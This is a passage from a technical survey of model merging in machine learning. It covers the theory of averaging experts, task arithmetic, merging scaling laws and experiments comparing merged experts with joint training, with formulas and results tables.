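Replacing the prediction of 14 with 18 raises the diversity from 9 to 25, but it also raises the average error from 10 to 34, so the combined prediction gets worse. The least diverse pair gives the best combined prediction. More diversity lowers the combined error only when the models' average error rises by less than the diversity does. This matters for merging because the usual way to make experts differ is to train each one on less data or narrower data, which also makes each one worse on the tasks as a whole.

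Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) proved exact decompositions of this kind for other losses in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, including cross-entropy, the loss that language models are trained to minimise. They conclude that diversity is to be traded off against the other sources of error, not maximised. No such decomposition exists for a plain count of wrong answers, and disagreement can then help or harm. When three classifiers vote, for example, the majority can correct the one that is wrong or overrule the only one that is right.

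These results describe ensembles. A merged model behaves like an ensemble of its experts only when their weights are close together. To see why, approximate each expert's output by a straight line around the average weights. The experts' deviations from the average sum to zero, so the first-order terms cancel, and the output of the merged model equals the average output up to a remainder that grows with the square of the distances. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) builds this into a formula for the expected error of M averaged models trained in the same way:

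error = bias² + variance/M + covariance · (M − 1)/M + O(d²)

The covariance measures how much the models make the same mistakes, and d measures their distance from the average. Averaging more models shrinks only the second term. The most useful experts therefore make different mistakes but have similar weights. Moving the weights apart makes the mistakes more varied, but eventually raises the last term more than it lowers the third.

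### Dividing a fixed amount of data

Suppose there are N training examples, and they can train either one model or K experts on N/K examples each. With n examples, let the random error in a weight have variance σ²/n. Each expert then has variance Kσ²/N. If the experts' errors are independent, averaging divides the variance by K:

(1/K) · (Kσ²/N) = σ²/N

This is the variance of one model trained on all N examples. With 8,000 examples and eight experts, splitting makes each expert's variance eight times as large and averaging makes it eight times smaller again. The merged model looks far better than any of its experts and is no better than joint training. (The sum is different if each new expert brings new data, because N then grows with K.)

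Statisticians have studied this case as one-shot averaging, in which separate machines each fit a model to a share of a large dataset and a central machine averages the results. In *On the Optimality of Averaging in Distributed Statistical Learning*, Rosenblatt and Nadler (2014) proved that if the number of parameters and machines stays fixed while the data on each machine grow, the ratio between the averaged model's error and the error of a model fitted to all the data approaches one. With finite data, several effects make the two errors differ.

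#### Bias from small samples

Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but small samples also cause errors that all point the same way. Suppose a model estimates the square of a mean μ by squaring the average of n examples. If single examples have variance s², the estimate is too high by s²/n on average. When N examples are split evenly among K experts, each expert's estimate is too high by Ks²/N on average, and so is the average of their estimates. The estimate from one model trained on all the data is too high by only s²/N on average. Rosenblatt and Nadler showed that, for a broad class of smooth problems, the leading bias of an averaged model is K times that of the model fitted to all the data.

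Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright (2012), in *Communication-Efficient Algorithms for Statistical Optimization*, worked out how far the splitting can go. Leaving out constants, the mean squared error of the average is at most of the order

1/N + (K/N)²

The first term is the ordinary variance and the second comes from the bias. The second is smaller than the first when K is less than the square root of N. With a million examples, the bias term is 1% of the variance term for 100 machines, equal to it for 1,000, and 100 times as large for 10,000.

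A correction can remove most of the bias. Each machine also fits a model to a random fraction r of its own data, whose bias is about 1/r times as large. If θ̄₁ is the average of the full fits and θ̄₂ that of the smaller ones, the combination

(θ̄₁ − rθ̄₂)/(1 − r)

cancels the leading bias. On 240 million records from a search engine, Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright found that this predicted clicks on advertisements substantially better than plain averaging. Huang and Huo (2015), in *A Distributed One-Step Estimator*, instead let the machines communicate once more after averaging, and showed that this one extra round is enough to match, in the limit, a model fitted to all the data.

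#### Curvature and the number of weights

Averaging also requires the loss's curvature to change smoothly. Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright constructed a loss with curvature 2 on one side of its optimum and 1 on the other. Estimates tend to land further from the optimum on the flatter side, so their average is biased toward that side by an amount of order 1/√n, where n is the number of examples per machine. The mean squared error is therefore no better in order than a single machine's, however many machines are used. In simulations by Rosenblatt and Nadler, splitting the data across machines lost little accuracy with linear models but sometimes a great deal with non-linear ones.

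They also studied linear models in which the number of parameters grows along with the data. Averaging is then less accurate than a joint fit from the start, and the loss of accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of machines. If a machine has fewer examples than the model has parameters, there is no limit to how many times worse averaging can be than a joint fit.

Fine-tuning a model with billions of weights is almost always in this last regime, so the favorable theorems do not cover it directly. One cause of failure there is dilution. Each expert learns only the weights that its own examples affect, so averaging weakens what it learned. However, the statistical results do not account for the shared base model, which keeps the experts close together and leaves weights that no example affects at sensible values.

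#### Correlated errors and noise from training

If the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ, the variance of their average becomes

(σ²/N) · (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With eight experts, a correlation of 0.1 between their errors makes the variance of the averaged error 70% higher than if the errors were independent. This hurts the merged model relative to joint training only if joint training avoids the shared errors. If the errors are correlated because the experts trained on near-copies of the same examples, joint training also does worse, because the pooled data contain fewer independent examples.

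Randomness in training can favour merging, as it does in a model soup. A jointly trained model keeps all the noise from its single run, while an average of K experts keeps about 1/K of it if their runs are independent.

#### Different optima

If the shares are domains instead of random samples, each expert approaches a different optimum, and more data does not bring the optima together. Consider a user who cares only about domain A. Giving expert B a share of 1 − λ in the merge moves the model away from A's optimum but also cancels some noise. For two experts with equally large noise, Zangooei and colleagues derived the best share for expert A:

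λ = (1 + κ)/(1 + 2κ), where κ = v(1 − ρ)/b

Here v is the loss that noise adds to one expert, b is the loss on task A from moving all the way to task B's optimum, measured on the same scale as v, and ρ is the correlation between the experts' errors. If κ is 10, the experts are noisy and their tasks are nearly the same, and the best share for expert A is 0.52. If κ is 0.1, the difference between the tasks outweighs the noise, and the best share for A is 0.92. More training data reduces v but doesn't change b, so a well-trained expert gains less from merging.

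### Task vectors as gradients

Merging after a very short fine-tuning run can be exactly the same as joint training. In gradient descent, each step moves the weights against the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to every weight. If each expert takes one step of size η on all of its own data, its task vector is

τᵢ = −η∇Lᵢ(θ₀)

Adding these vectors with a coefficient α gives θ₀ − αη(∇L₁ + ∇L₂ + …), which is one step of size αη on the sum of the tasks' losses. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino et al., 2025) proves this and shows that merging and joint training differ from the second step on, because each expert then computes its gradient at its own weights, while joint training computes all the gradients at shared weights. The gap is proportional to η² and to the curvature of the losses. The paper's upper bound on the gap, which covers simple feed-forward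 networks, grows with the square of the number of steps.

The table shows results for one weight that starts at zero. Task A has curvature 4 and its optimum at +1, task B has curvature 1 and its optimum at −2, and the step size is 0.1. The merge adds both task vectors at full strength, and each loss is the sum over the two tasks. The base model's loss is 4.

| Steps | Expert A | Expert B | Merged | Joint | Loss, merged | Loss, joint |
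|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| 2 | 0.64 | −0.38 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 3.65 | 3.63 |
| Many | 1.00 | −2.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 | 8.50 | 3.60 |

Both experts keep improving on their own tasks, but the merged model soon becomes worse than the base model. Averaging the finished experts would give a weight of −0.5 and a loss of 5.6, which is also higher than the base model's loss.

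Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues looked for the same pattern in image classifiers trained on seven datasets. The first pass through the data accounted for the largest share of the total gradient, and the gradients of the first five passes all had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of the first. Models merged after a single pass did about as well as models merged after full training. The theorem applies only loosely to this experiment because it treats a pass through the data as one step, whereas ordinary training takes many small steps per pass, often with optimisers such as Adam that rescale each weight's gradient.

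Choi and Kim divide a collection of datasets so that the experts disagree as much as possible along curved directions, which makes the gain in the quadratic identity larger. But after one gradient step, the average of the experts is the same however the data is divided into equal groups, because the average of the group gradients is the overall gradient. At that point, a split with more conflict makes the experts worse without changing the merged model. Any advantage has to come from later steps or from better performance on new data, and only experiments can show whether there is one.

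There is some sign that merged models perform better on new data. Choi and Kim's merged model had a training loss of 1.17 after one pass and 1.33 after six, while their jointly trained model had losses of 0.56 and 0.06. But the merged model scored higher on held-out benchmarks. It had moved only about a third as far from the base model, which may have protected it from overfitting.

In *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) derive an upper bound on the merged model's error that depends on training length and learning rate. Longer training and higher learning rates reduce the part of the bound that comes from imperfect fitting, but increase the part that measures how much the merged weights would change if one training example were different. The merged model should therefore improve with more training and then get worse. They observed this pattern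 in thousands of fine-tuning and merging runs on 20 image tasks.

### Weight disentanglement

Gradients also show when training on one task leaves another undisturbed. A small training step on an example x′ changes the network's output for another example x by an amount that depends on

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists how sensitive the output for x is to each weight. If medical and legal inputs depend on different weights, the product is zero and neither task affects the other. Researchers call k the neural tangent kernel. It describes a whole training run only if the output changes in proportion to the weights:

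f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(x; θ₀)

Earlier work suggested that task arithmetic succeeds because fine-tuning stays within the range where this approximation holds. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested this idea in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, using CLIP models and the eight image tasks. They first put the ordinary task vectors into the linear approximation and measured how well it worked. Then they fine-tuned the linear approximation itself, which they call linearised fine-tuning, and merged the resulting task vectors. The "kept" columns give the merged model's accuracy as a percentage of the separate experts' accuracy.

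| Merge of eight tasks | Smaller CLIP, accuracy | Smaller CLIP, kept | Larger CLIP, accuracy | Larger CLIP, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4 | – | 64.4 | – |
| Ordinary task arithmetic | 71.4 | 76.5 | 85.1 | 88.8 |
| Ordinary task vectors, linear approximation | 57.1 | 81.9 | 75.2 | 90.0 |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 76.5 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 93.5 |

The second method's accuracy is far below the first's, so ordinary task arithmetic depends on non-linear behaviour that the approximation leaves out. But the linear models kept more of what their own experts could do, and training the linear models directly gave the best merge. Direct training also improved negation. For the smaller model, accuracy on the task to be forgotten fell to 10.9% instead of 24.0%, with no extra drop in ImageNet accuracy.

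Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues concluded that task arithmetic needs a different property, which they named weight disentanglement. A model has it if adding all the task vectors gives the same output as adding only the relevant one:

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ) = f(x; θ₀ + αᵢτᵢ) for every input x from task i

For inputs that belong to none of the tasks, the output must equal the base model's. How far a model falls short was measured by adding two task vectors and counting how often the predicted label differed from the one that the relevant vector gave alone. In CLIP, the label rarely changed when both coefficients were small and often changed when they exceeded one, which fits the finding that the best coefficients usually lie below one. The linear models tolerated larger coefficients.

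A disentangled merge preserves the effect of each task vector at its chosen strength, including any errors it causes, so disentanglement does not guarantee accuracy. The definition also requires tasks whose inputs do not overlap. This is reasonable for traffic signs and satellite images but less so for language, where a question about medical negligence belongs to both medicine and law.

Disentanglement seems to come from pre-training. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned randomly initialised copies of the smaller model, the experts averaged 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks, but adding their task vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network. In the pre-trained model, they found that the patterns the kernel uses to represent a set of satellite images were much stronger on those images than on photographs of cars, as expected if the two tasks rely on different parts of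 the model.

Linearised fine-tuning needs extra computation in both training and use to evaluate the linear approximation, and its advantage over ordinary task arithmetic was smaller for the larger model, at 3.4 points instead of 5.1. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) adds a penalty during linearised fine-tuning for changing the model's behaviour on the other tasks. The penalty uses a merged matrix of curvature estimates in place of those tasks' data, so unlike Resolving Interference, the method needs no inputs from the other domains.

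## Experiments that add experts and data together

The largest merging experiments add experts one at a time and measure the merged model after each addition. The experts are usually trained on different domains, so each new one also adds training data and covers another subject. If the loss falls as experts are added, the cause may be the number of experts, the extra data or the wider coverage.

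### The merging scaling law

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured 10,866 merged models. They started with Qwen2.5 language models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. At each size they trained nine experts: five in branches of mathematics and one each in biology, chemistry, physics and code. They divided 93,700 problems among the maths experts, and trained each science expert on 20,000 examples and the code expert on 82,000.

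They merged the experts by plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. The merging coefficients always added up to the same total (0.8 for task arithmetic and 1 for the others), so each expert counted for less as more joined. For each number of experts k from one to nine, the researchers merged every possible set of k experts, or a sample of the sets for the larger models. They measured the cross-entropy loss on 30 million held-out tokens per domain and averaged it over the sets. One formula fitted the results:

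E[L | N, k] = L* + B · N^(−β) + A₀ · N^(−γ) / (k + b)

E[L | N, k] is the average loss of a merge of k experts with N billion weights each, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms form a floor that the loss approaches as k grows, and this floor is lower for larger models. The last term is a tail that shrinks as experts are added. With the constants for biology and plain averaging, the floor is 0.81 for a model with 32 billion weights. A single expert has a loss of 0.96, and merges of two, five and nine experts have losses of 0.89, 0.84 and 0.83.

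Across domains and model sizes, merging five experts typically achieved 85% of the improvement from one expert to nine, and merging six achieved 90%. A curve fitted to the results for one, two and four experts predicted the other results well, so a team could use it to decide when to stop adding experts.

Model size affected the loss more than the number of experts did. Averaged over the nine domains, going from one expert to all nine merged lowered the loss from 0.816 to 0.739 for the smallest model and from 0.493 to 0.430 for the one with 32 billion weights. Most of the benefit of size comes from the lower floor, although Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to merge. In eight of the nine domains, the tail hardly shrank as the models grew. By their formula, getting within 0.01 of the floor in biology takes about 18 experts at either size. In code, it takes eight experts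 for the smallest model and five for the 32-billion-weight model.

### The theorem behind the law

Wang and colleagues derive the 1/k tail by treating the experts as independent random draws. Let μ be the mean task vector and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how much the task vectors vary around that mean in each direction. If k experts share a total coefficient of c equally, each gets c/k, and the merged change is cμ plus a random error with covariance c²Σ/k.

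The next step is to expand the loss around the point θ₀ + cμ. The part proportional to the error averages to zero. The quadratic part remains, and everything after it shrinks faster than 1/k:

E[L | N, k] = L∞ + A/k + O(k^(−3/2)), where A = ½c² Tr(HΣ)

H is the Hessian of the loss, and the trace Tr(HΣ) adds up curvature times variance over all directions, as in the quadratic identity. The floor is

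L∞ = L(θ₀) + c g·μ + ½c² μᵀHμ

where g is the gradient at the base model. This approximates the loss after moving from the base model by c times the mean task vector.

When experts differ more along curved directions, A rises, and so does the gain over the average expert. The floor does not depend on Σ, so more diversity cannot lower it if the mean task vector stays the same.

The theorem covers only equal coefficients. It applies to TIES and DARE if the edited task vectors replace the original ones. The experiments show that the floor and tail follow power laws in model size, but the theorem does not explain why.

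### More experts, more data and wider coverage

One biology expert trained on 20,000 examples, while the nine experts together trained on 235,700. Adding experts therefore also adds training data, and only a comparison that holds the total amount of training data fixed could separate the effect of more data from the effect of merging.

The curve also starts from a weak baseline. At k = 1, the biology loss is the mean over all nine experts, eight of which never trained on biology. A random set of k experts includes the biology expert with probability k/9, and a plain average then gives that expert a coefficient of 1/k, so its average coefficient is 1/9 for every k. Larger merges therefore contain no more biology on average, but they vary less around the same mean.

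This explains much of the curve's shape. For a quadratic loss and a fixed pool of nine experts, the share of the total improvement that merges of k experts achieve is exactly

(1 − 1/k) / (1 − 1/9)

which is 90% for five experts and 94% for six, slightly more than the measured 85% and 90%. The flattening at five or six experts therefore says little about how many domains a model can hold.

The loss levelled off later with a larger pool of experts. Wang and colleagues added seven domains, including medicine, Japanese and Korean, to a Llama model with 3 billion weights. The mean loss fell from 0.777 with two experts to 0.644 with all 16. Merges of six experts achieved 54% of that improvement, compared with 76% if the loss had fallen exactly as 1/k, where k is the number of experts. The loss on code fell until 12 experts were merged, then rose slightly from 0.485 to 0.491.

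The averages also combine helpful and harmful additions. With DARE and 32 billion weights, adding the biology expert to a merge lowered the loss on chemistry by 0.076 on average, whereas adding the algebra expert raised the loss on physics by 0.026. Science experts helped one another most, and maths experts helped one another a little.

Wang and colleagues also report that merging approaches the loss of joint training while using almost no computing time. Merging nine experts at all seven sizes took 1.1 to 1.4 GPU-hours, depending on the method, not counting the time spent training the experts.

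### Why the average improves while each expert's ability fades

Wang and colleagues also benchmarked merges of up to five 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 experts, in maths, code, languages, safety and instruction following. With task arithmetic, the mean score rose from 41.1 for single experts to 45.6 for merges of three and 46.9 for all five. For the 3-billion-weight Llama, the mean score stopped rising at about three experts. The researchers note that benchmark scores can level off earlier than the loss, and they do not claim that the scores follow the same law.

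Large losses on individual tests are not visible in the mean. The table compares, in percent, the merge of all five 8-billion-weight experts with the average expert and the best single expert on each test.

| Test | Average expert | Best single expert | All five merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (hard maths problems) | 18.0 | 46.8 | 27.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 36.9 | 83.5 | 67.9 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 29.6 | 54.3 | 42.1 |
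| MBPP+ (programming) | 48.1 | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 25.1 | 54.5 | 25.1 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests refused) | 47.6 | 81.6 | 42.8 |

The merged model beats the average expert on four of these six tests but the best expert on only one. It scores no better than the average expert on following instructions, and it refuses fewer harmful requests. The published mean cannot reflect this loss of safety because it includes both the share of harmful answers and the share of refusals for each safety test, and these always add up to 100%.

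The MATH-500 scores below are grouped by whether the merge includes the expert that is good at maths. Each score is the mean over all merges of that size.

| Experts merged | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All merges | 18.0 | 22.3 | 25.4 | 26.8 | 27.2 |
| Merges with the maths expert | 46.8 | 40.0 | 34.8 | 30.4 | 27.2 |
| Merges without it | 10.8 | 10.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 | – |

The top row rises because larger merges are more likely to include the maths expert, so adding experts helps someone who picks a merge at random. Once a merge includes that expert, every addition lowers the score. Dilution probably accounts for much of this loss, because the coefficients add up to 0.8 and each expert in a merge of five gets only 0.16.

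### The limit set by correlated experts

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from similar mathematics. They treat the weight changes in each LoRA expert as random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², and assume that any two experts have correlation ρ. If the n merging coefficients α add up to one, the merged change has variance

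σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)(α₁² + α₂² + … + αₙ²))

With equal coefficients this is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). If ρ is 0.2, the variance is 0.6σ² for two experts, 0.36σ² for five and 0.28σ² for ten, and it never falls below 0.2σ². Wang, Xu and colleagues infer a limit on useful merges. If each new expert must lower the variance by at least Δ, then

n ≤ σ²(1 − ρ)/Δ

This limit is loose. With equal coefficients, the nth expert lowers the variance by σ²(1 − ρ)/(n(n − 1)). If ρ is 0.2 and Δ is 1% of σ², the limit is 80 experts, but the tenth lowers the variance by less than Δ.

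However, a lower variance is not always an improvement. Because the changes have mean zero, their variance measures the size of the merged change. When it falls, averaging is shrinking what the experts learned separately and leaving what they share. In the scaling law, the shared part is the mean task vector, which determines the floor. Both theorems therefore describe a merge that approaches a limit at the rate 1/k, and neither implies that the average result must get worse after some number of experts.

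Scores also level off as more experts are merged. Wang, Xu and colleagues merged two to ten LoRA experts built on Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion weights, using GENOME and Model Swarms, which search for good merges by varying a population of models. GENOME's score on the MATH benchmark was 11.8 with two experts, 15.8 with four and 15.4 with ten, and its score on common-sense questions was 64.5 with two, 71.1 with six and 69.9 with ten.

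The same researchers trained experts in physics, chemistry, biology, finance and medicine, and tested them on writing titles and translating texts in the three sciences. On chemistry titles, the 8-billion-weight Llama base model scored 44.4 and the chemistry expert 58.5. A merge of the three science experts scored 61.8, and adding the finance and medicine experts barely changed the score, to 61.5. The merged model beat the chemistry expert in its own domain, probably because writing a title takes much the same skill in any science, so the other experts had been trained on it too.

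Wang, Xu and colleagues recommend merging experts with low correlation, but their direct test only weakly supports this. On physics titles, a physics expert merged with a chemistry expert scored 56.2 and two merged physics experts scored 56.1, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. They also propose reshaping the merged weights so that extreme values become more common, and report that this let more experts contribute on several tests. In the version published a year later (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), they use 19 benchmarks instead of 12 and still report a threshold beyond which extra experts add almost nothing.

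### Merging a hundred experts

The loss of each expert's ability becomes severe with far more domains. Li, Han and Ji (2026), in *Change Partners at Every Layer*, fine-tuned a CLIP model on each of 100 image tasks, from bird species to medical scans, and merged all the experts into one model. They chose the overall merging coefficient on validation data. The table gives mean accuracy in percent. ACE-Merging is a newer method that uses estimates of each layer's inputs to keep that layer's outputs close to the experts'.

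| Model | Smaller CLIP | Larger CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.1 | 48.1 |
| Task arithmetic | 43.3 | 48.8 |
| TSV-Merge | 53.9 | 64.7 |
| Iso-CTS | 54.6 | 66.7 |
| ACE-Merging | 57.2 | 68.4 |
| Separate experts | 85.7 | 89.8 |

For the smaller model, task arithmetic kept about 3% of the improvement that fine-tuning gave each expert on its own task, and ACE-Merging kept about 35%. For the larger model, ACE-Merging kept almost half. Even the task arithmetic merge would probably beat the average expert across all 100 tasks, because each expert trained on only one of them.

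Li, Han and Ji recover much of the lost accuracy by merging the experts in groups. Balanced random regrouping works as follows:

1. At each layer, or at each weight matrix, shuffle the experts and divide them into K groups of equal size.
2. Merge the weights of each group at that point in the network with any existing method.
3. Repeat with a new random division at the next layer or matrix.
4. To process an image from a given task, use the weights of whichever group contains that task's expert at each point.

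The system stores K versions of the network, so it takes more memory than a merged model but less than 100 separate experts. It has to know which task an image belongs to. An image still passes through only one version of each layer. For the smaller CLIP model with TSV-Merge, accuracy was as follows.

| Grouping | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same partners throughout the network | 68.3 | 73.8 | 78.0 |
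| New partners at every weight matrix | 72.4 | 78.4 | 82.0 |

Changing partners helps because merging an expert with others shifts the network's final output a little at every layer. If φᵤ is the shift caused by merging at layer u, the squared error is approximately

Σᵤ ‖φᵤ‖² + 2 Σᵤ<ᵥ φᵤ · φᵥ

When the same partners are used throughout, their shifts tend to point in similar directions, which makes the second sum larger. Drawing partners independently makes the part of that sum caused by repetition average to zero. Li, Han and Ji estimated how closely each partner's shifts align across layers, and the total was positive for all 100 tasks. The approximation is rough, since its error at full merge strength was about as large as the change in the output. The measured error still fell for all four merging methods they tested.

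Merging groups of experts with similar task vectors worked less well than merging random groups of the same size in 17 of 20 comparisons, although grouping similar experts might seem the best way to avoid conflict. One likely reason is that grouping by similarity repeatedly puts the same experts together. When the researchers grouped experts by similarity at every weight matrix, two experts grouped at one matrix were grouped again at another 27% of the time, compared with 9% for random groups.

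### Model size and the choice of method

Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, found that larger models can absorb more experts, and that different merging methods perform very similarly at larger scales. In the CLIP results, the larger model also kept more of what the 100 experts had learned.

In the language-model experiments, Wang, Gu and colleagues also found small differences between methods, about 2% or less when merging eight experts with 32 billion weights. But the differences did not shrink steadily as the number of experts grew. With 32 billion weights, TIES with a coefficient of 0.5 had 1.7% lower loss than plain averaging for two experts and 2.3% lower for nine. Task arithmetic went from 1.2% better than averaging for two experts to 1.2% worse for nine.

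All four of those methods are simple and work weight by weight. The choice of method mattered much more for the 100 image experts, where ACE-Merging beat task arithmetic by 14 to 20 points. *Scaling Laws in Model Merging* covers all 247 ways to merge two or more of eight LoRA image experts. It also reports that methods using KnOTS, a singular value decomposition that aligns the LoRA changes before merging, have a growing advantage as more experts are merged.

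A merged model nearly matched the separate experts when the base model was large and there were only ten tasks. Li, Han and Ji merged ten experts that answer questions about images, built on Qwen2-VL with 7 billion weights. The separate experts averaged 87.0, the ACE-Merging model 86.7 and the task arithmetic model 79.4. With the much smaller InternVL2.5, the experts averaged 81.1, ACE-Merging 76.7 and task arithmetic 66.7.

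## Experiments that divide a fixed amount of data among experts

In the scaling-law experiments, every new expert brought its own training data, so the experiments could not show whether dividing the data helped. Experiments with a fixed amount of data train one model and a group of experts on the same total number of examples or tokens. Theory predicts that the two approaches will perform equally well if each expert gets a random sample of the data and the experts' errors are independent. Researchers usually divide the data by task or subject, train for many steps and test the models on benchmarks that differ from the training data, and any of these choices can make one approach perform better than the other.

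### Splitting tasks by conflict

Choi and Kim (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Split the conflict, merge the gains*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 136 tasks from Vision-FLAN, a collection of instructions and questions about images. Their method, MERIT, used the same total number of training tokens as joint training.

Two datasets conflict when a training step that lowers the loss on one raises it on the other. In that case their gradients point in opposing directions. MERIT puts conflicting datasets in different groups, in five steps:

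1. Take up to 200 examples from each dataset, compute their average gradient at the base model's weights, and calculate the cosine between every pair of gradients.
2. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which a set of points varies most, to the table of cosines. This gives each dataset a position on the main axes of disagreement.
3. Cut the datasets into two groups with equal numbers of examples along the first axis. Cutting again along the second and third axes gives four and then eight groups.
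4. Fine-tune one copy of the base model on each group, with no communication between the training runs.
5. Average the experts' weights once, in proportion to the number of tokens each expert trained on.

Suppose two datasets require one-word answers and two require descriptions, and the cosine is 0.6 within each pair and −0.2 between pairs. The first axis separates one-word answers from descriptions, so each expert learns one style. A random division into two pairs would separate the styles only a third of the time.

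Choi and Kim compared MERIT with random splits into the same number of groups. Their random splits assign whole datasets to groups, not single examples, so those experts also train on different tasks. The table gives scores on LLaVA-W, which asks open-ended questions about images, and TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, followed by the mean of the other six test benchmarks and the mean of all eight.

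| Training | LLaVA-W | TextVQA | Other six | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.2 | 61.2 | 52.5 | 53.7 |
| Joint, one pass through the data | 41.9 | 68.0 | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| Joint, two passes | 42.8 | 63.4 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Random split, 2 groups | 44.5 | 70.4 | 53.7 | 54.6 |
| Random split, 4 groups | 40.6 | 70.4 | 54.0 | 54.4 |
| Random split, 8 groups | 42.2 | 73.7 | 53.4 | 54.5 |
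| MERIT, 2 groups | 43.1 | 72.4 | 54.3 | 55.2 |
| MERIT, 4 groups | 47.4 | 74.1 | 54.0 | 55.7 |
| MERIT, 8 groups | 52.0 | 75.2 | 54.8 | 57.0 |

Random splits tied with joint training, since their lead of 0.1 to 0.3 points is no larger than the variation between joint training runs, which scored from 54.1 to 54.6. MERIT with eight groups gained 2.7 points over joint training and scored higher in all five repetitions. A one-sided test gave p = 0.031, the lowest value possible with five pairs. The baseline was fair, since Choi and Kim searched for the best batch size for joint training but used a single fixed batch size for MERIT.

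#### Where the gain comes from

LLaVA-W and TextVQA account for about four fifths of the 2.7 points. On the other six benchmarks, MERIT with eight groups beat one pass of joint training by 0.7 points and scored slightly lower than two passes did.

MERIT mostly avoided a loss on LLaVA-W, where no method in the table improved on the base model's score of 53.2. Joint training lowered the score to 41.9 because the model began giving very short answers, which Choi and Kim attribute to competition between short-answer and conversational tasks. Shown a film scene and asked about its significance, the jointly trained model answered only "love", while the eight-group MERIT model described a romantic moment between the two main characters and its place in the story. Averaging eight experts is not enough to prevent the drop, since the eight-group random split scored 42.2.

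On TextVQA, by contrast, randomly splitting the data into eight groups gained 5.7 points over joint training, and MERIT gained 7.2. Most of MERIT's improvement therefore came from splitting and averaging, regardless of how the data was grouped.

After one pass, the four-group MERIT model still had about twice the jointly trained model's loss on the training mixture, so its higher benchmark scores do not mean that it learned more from the data. Someone who wanted the best performance on the training tasks could prefer the jointly trained model.

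Choi and Kim also made model soups by training two, three or four copies on the full mixture in different random orders. These soups scored 55.4, 55.0 and 54.9 respectively, but used two to four times as many training tokens because each copy saw all the data. The soup of two scored 54.8 on the other six benchmarks, as high as the eight-group MERIT model, but it still gave short answers and scored only 45.0 on LLaVA-W.

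K-means, a standard method for sorting points into clusters, is a simpler way to group similar tasks. On eleven benchmarks, excluding LLaVA-W, it scored 55.5, 56.4 and 56.5 with two, four and eight groups, while MERIT scored 56.3, 56.6 and 57.2. Part of the advantage over random splits may therefore come from grouping similar tasks, regardless of the method used.

#### Text-only tasks and larger models

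On text, splitting tasks by conflict rather than at random made almost no difference. Choi and Kim fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 66 tasks from the FLAN collection and reported average scores over eight benchmarks. One pass of joint training scored 57.6. Random splits into two and four groups scored 58.2 and 58.3, and MERIT scored 58.1 and 58.4 with the same numbers of groups. Splitting the data and averaging the resulting models therefore improved on one pass of joint training by about 0.7 points, but two passes of joint training also reached 58.3.

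A larger test used a 7-billion-weight model that handles images and text, fine-tuned on 1.6 million examples from 176 sources. MERIT with four groups beat joint training in all three runs, but only by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 points. A further comparison, run once, started from a stronger base model that had trained on 2.9 million additional image captions.

| Model | LLaVA-W | MMVet | MathVista | MMMU | Mean of eight |
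|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger base model | 67.1 | 34.0 | 39.4 | 45.1 | 58.9 |
| Joint training | 50.2 | 41.5 | 49.7 | 47.4 | 60.9 |
| MERIT, 4 groups | 66.2 | 39.1 | 43.0 | 44.8 | 61.5 |

Joint training beat MERIT by 6.7 points on MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about images, and by 2.6 points on MMMU, which tests expert-level reasoning in many subjects. It also led on MMVet, another test of open-ended answers. MERIT has the higher mean only because of LLaVA-W. Without that benchmark, joint training averages 62.4, MERIT 60.8 and the base model 57.8, so MERIT gained about two thirds as much as joint training. Which is better therefore depends on whether a user cares more about open-ended conversation or reasoning about images. Choi and Kim's 7B results include no random splits, so they do not show how much of the difference came from separating conflicting tasks.

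#### Plain averaging against other merging methods

Choi and Kim also tried replacing the average in the last step with methods designed to reduce interference. They applied each method to the same four 7B experts and averaged the results over three runs. The experts were built on the weaker base model, which had scored 47.7.

| Merging method | Mean of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Token-weighted average | 55.5 |
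| TIES | 50.4 |
| TSV-Merge | 46.1 |
| Iso-CTS | 45.4 |
| STAR | 41.0 |

STAR, like TSV-Merge and Iso-CTS, breaks the weight changes into singular directions. It keeps the strongest ones and rescales them. All three methods did worse than the base model and trailed the plain average by 5 to 15 points.

Choi and Kim's explanation is that each expert holds information the others lack, so trimming its changes or rotating its directions discards something useful. But they ran every method with its default settings. The methods that work on singular directions usually need validation data to set the overall strength of the merged change, and a change that is too strong can ruin a model even if its direction is good. The comparison therefore shows that plain averaging is the safer choice without tuning, but not that it would beat tuned versions of the other methods.

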